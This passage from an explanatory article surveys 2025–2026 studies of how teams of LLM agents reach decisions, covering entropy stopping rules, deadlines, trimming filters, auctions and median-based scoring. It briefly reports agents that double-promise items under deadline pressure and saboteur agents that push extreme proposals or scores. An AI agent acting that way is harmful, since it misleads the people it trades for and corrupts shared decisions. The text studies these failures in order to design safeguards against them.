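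Another way to decide when to stop is to measure how scattered the answers are. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) use Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents that choose answer i. H is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum, H_max, when the agents split evenly among all the options. The team stops when H falls below

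H_max · (1 − e^(−0.14n))

where n is the number of agents. With four options, H_max is 2. The limit is 0.69 for three agents, and a two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, so three agents must be unanimous. For seven agents the limit is 1.25. A split of four to three, with an entropy of 0.99, ends the discussion, but a split of four, two and one, at 1.38, does not. The rule can thus accept a narrow lead over one rival and reject a wider lead over two.

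Bilgin and colleagues applied this rule and several others to the same debates. The entropy rule did best with seven agents on questions with ten options, though a team that mixed three models scored about the same (51.0 per cent) as its best model alone (51.4 per cent). Unanimity, with a majority vote as a fallback, did best with five agents on questions with four options. With two of the models, a single agent was more accurate than the teams on legal contracts. Having GPT-5 mini judge the arguments helped teams of weaker models most, so some of the benefit probably came from the judge's own ability.

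*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) treats the choice of when to stop collecting votes as a trade-off between accuracy and delay. It proposes a rule that responds to votes as they arrive, since a 6–0 lead is better evidence of what the whole group wants than a 4–3 lead.

All these rules still need a deadline, and agents can be bad at keeping one. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, one acting for the employer and the other for the candidate. Each pair had four to six minutes, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud.

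| GPT-5.1 agents' information about the limit | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
| :- | :- |
| Total time, once at the start | 4% |
| Total time, then the time left at every turn | 32% |
| A limit of 5 to 9 turns instead of a time limit | 98 to 100% |

The agents could compromise but handled time badly. Five messages of the average length in the timed runs would have taken about three minutes, less than the shortest limit. Repeating the total time did not reliably help. A developer who wants to prevent stalls should therefore count rounds, or at least show agents the time left. The agents had partly conflicting objectives, so the experiment is more relevant to specialists than most tests of voting. But there were only two agents, and either could accept the other's offer without consulting anyone else.

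Pressure to finish can also make agents commit carelessly. In *BazaarBench* (2026), where agents trade second-hand goods on behalf of different people, agents agreed to 1,921 deals under deadline pressure and 1,457 without it. The share of completed purchases with a seller problem rose from 14 to 19 per cent. In nearly all the problem purchases under pressure, the seller had promised the same item to another buyer. The agents under pressure also had explicit targets to meet, so the deadline may not have been the only cause.

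### Removing extreme proposals

If the decision is a number, software can help agents agree by hiding the outliers. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* borrows such a filter from distributed computing. Suppose seven agents propose these numbers, and the filter removes the two lowest and the two highest.

1. The software collects the proposals: 18, 15, 44, 12, 17, 15, 14.
2. It sorts them: 12, 14, 15, 15, 17, 18, 44.
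3. It drops the two lowest and the two highest, leaving 15, 15, 17.
4. Each agent sees only those three numbers and makes a new proposal.

The original list averages 19.3, and the remaining numbers average 15.7. The agents no longer have to decide how to treat the 44, and they all start the next round from nearly the same value.

In the test without saboteurs, the filter raised agreement from 6 runs out of 10 to all 10. It removed the six numbers at each end, and leaving only the middle three of the 15 proposals would make agreement more likely, but the difference could be chance in samples this small. The benefit is clearer with four saboteurs, where agreement rose from 20 to 100 per cent. Those saboteurs pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes proposals. A saboteur that proposed a number near the middle could get through.

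The same filter would discard a lone expert's proposal. Suppose the seven numbers are proposals for the percentage of sign-ins that need an extra check, and 44 comes from the security agent, the only one that has read about a recent attack. The software drops 44 before anyone sees it, and drops it again if the security agent repeats it. The expert's view therefore has no weight at all, not even the inadequate weight it would have in a team that averages its members' numbers.

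A high number would survive the filter only if at least three agents proposed high numbers, so the expert would first have to persuade two teammates. To do that, the agents would need to exchange reasons, which they did not do in this experiment. No number was better than any other in their game, so the filter could not remove a right answer. Teams of specialists can more safely use such a filter to set aside faulty readings than to settle a disagreement between experts.

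### Auctions instead of orders

Shared rules may be better suited to dividing up work than to choosing one answer. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulated four defenders protecting an area from two or four intruders for 40 seconds. Every second, each defender needed a task, such as pursuing an intruder, guarding a position or searching part of the map. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

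In the commanded team, one defender assigned each member a task. In the other two teams, a formula gave each defender a score for every possible task, and the language model could adjust the scores slightly. Each independent defender took its highest-scoring task. Defenders in the auction team exchanged their scores as bids, and a fixed algorithm used the bids to assign the tasks.

| | Auction | Commander | Independent |
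| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Episodes in which an intruder got through | 15% | 32% | 29% |
| Checks that found two defenders on the same task, with perfect communication | 0% | Almost none | 68% |
| Change in episodes lost when radio range was short | −2 points | +18 points | +12 points |

The clearest comparison is between the auction and independent teams, which used the same model and scoring formula. Settling conflicts by auction roughly halved the rate at which intruders got through. Without the auction, several defenders often chased one intruder while another went unpursued.

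The commander also avoided duplicate work, but only 16 of its 39,077 assignments were for scouting. Intruders went unseen for 59 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent against the auction team. This may have more to do with this particular commander than with having a commander. The auction team's formula already gave searching some value, whereas the commander had to decide to search without such a formula. With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as commander, intruders got through in 8 of 60 episodes with perfect communication, down from 15.

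The auction depended on the agents having little power over it. When Ullah and colleagues let the cheaper model set the weights in the formula, intruders got through in 53 per cent of episodes instead of 15. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better when it set the weights. A company could make a good rule useless by letting a weak agent change it.

The defenders all had the same goal, but a security agent and a cost agent bidding for a shared budget would have a reason to exaggerate, and nothing in this auction would have stopped them.

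### Letting the agents settle each conflict

A simple rule can also be too rigid. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) placed two to six simulated robots on a grid with an equal number of goals. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and the team finished when the last robot arrived. The robots exchanged their rankings of the goals once. If two robots chose the same goal, a fixed rule assigned it to the robot with the lower number.

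Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. The fixed rule gives G to robot 1, so robot 2 goes to H and the team finishes after 8 steps. If robot 2 gets G instead, robot 1 goes to H and the team finishes after 5.

In the alternative method, each robot in a conflict separately named the robot that should get the goal. If they all named the same one, that robot got it. If not, they waited a step and tried once more. After a second disagreement the software chose at random, so the robots could not disagree forever.

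With all seven models, the agents finished 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner on average when they made their own decisions than when they followed the fixed rule. The number of unfinished runs fell from 37 to 9. Five of the models agreed at the first attempt in more than 90 per cent of conflicts, while Llama 3.1 8B agreed in 61 per cent and needed the random choice in 16 per cent. Some runs still took longer than they would have under the fixed rule.

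These agents agreed much more easily than the agents in the number game, probably because their instructions listed how each choice would affect the team's finishing time. One choice was usually best, and every agent could see which. A better fixed rule could have used the same figures to solve the example without a language model, by giving each disputed goal to whichever robot produced the shorter finishing time. Sinishaw and colleagues show only that agents can beat a poorer rule than this.

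The robots were also identical, with the same information and the same aim. If each had cared only about its own journey, both would have had reason to name themselves.

### Scoring answers without a leader

For decisions about quality, a team can separate writing answers from judging them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a protocol, DecentLLMs, that does this without a leader.

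Several worker agents first answer a question in parallel, without communicating. Several evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20, where higher is better, on each of five criteria: whether it contradicts known facts, invents facts, departs from the instructions, departs from the context, or reasons badly. Each evaluator therefore gives each answer five scores, which can be treated as a point in five-dimensional space.

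The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with the geometric median, the point z that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖z − A_k‖

Here A_k is evaluator k's list of scores and ‖z − A_k‖ is that list's distance from z. The answer with the highest combined score wins. On a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If five evaluators gave an answer total scores of 0, 80, 84, 88 and 90, the average would be 68.4 and the median 84, so a saboteur that always gave zero would have little effect on the median. The method works as long as most evaluators are honest. In one example with eight honest evaluators, it still chose an honest worker's answer when there were six dishonest evaluators, but failed when there were seven.

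On 100 difficult academic questions, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two methods in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. Instead of running those methods, they assumed that the leader would propose an answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list and that the others would accept it. The comparison therefore assumes a mediocre leader, and a good one might have proposed the best answer.

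The protocol is leaderless only in that no single agent decides. The evaluators have authority over the workers, and most evaluators ran on stronger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Their judgment was imperfect. In one published example, they scored a wrong answer at 83.0 and a correct one at 55.6, although a correct answer still won.

A median has the same weakness as the trimming filter. If only the security evaluator can detect a dangerous flaw in an answer, its score of zero looks the same as sabotage and barely affects the median. The team could instead let each evaluator score only its own subject, but it would then lose its protection against a dishonest specialist.

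### Matching the rule to the failure

No rule in these experiments deals with every way a team can fail. A quorum doesn't help when every agent has left out the decisive fact, and a round of disclosure may not change the positions of agents that already know one another's reasons.

| Failure | Possible rule | Evidence so far |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Nobody accepts in time | A visible deadline or turn limit | Tested on pairs of negotiators, not on larger specialist teams |
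| One member blocks the rest | A quorum, with a tie-break at the deadline | Tested on agents with personas, which seldom stalled anyway |
| Members leave out what they know | A disclosure round before the vote | Tested on hidden profiles, with large gains, including with Consilience |
| Members duplicate work | An auction that ordinary software settles | Tested in one simulation with a shared goal |
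| An agent commits before reading its messages | A block on committing while messages are unread | Tested on group bookings, with a clear gain |
| Members follow different criteria | A ranked list of priorities | Tested on the merge queue, where someone outside the team supplied the ranking |
| The team overrules its expert | Each specialist decides on its own subject | Not tested directly |

Some of these rules could work together. The sign-in agents might disclose their private facts, discuss the designs for a fixed number of rounds, and then vote, with a tie-break if the votes split three ways or form a circle. Nobody appears to have tested such a combination on agents with conflicting orders.

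Conflicting criteria are the hardest case to settle without authority. If the company ranks the criteria, a program can pick a design without any discussion. It picks A if protection comes first, B if cost does, and C if ease of use does. If the agents tried to agree on the ranking themselves, each would have the same reason to insist on its own criterion as it had to insist on its own design. Someone with authority therefore has to rank the criteria before the agents begin.
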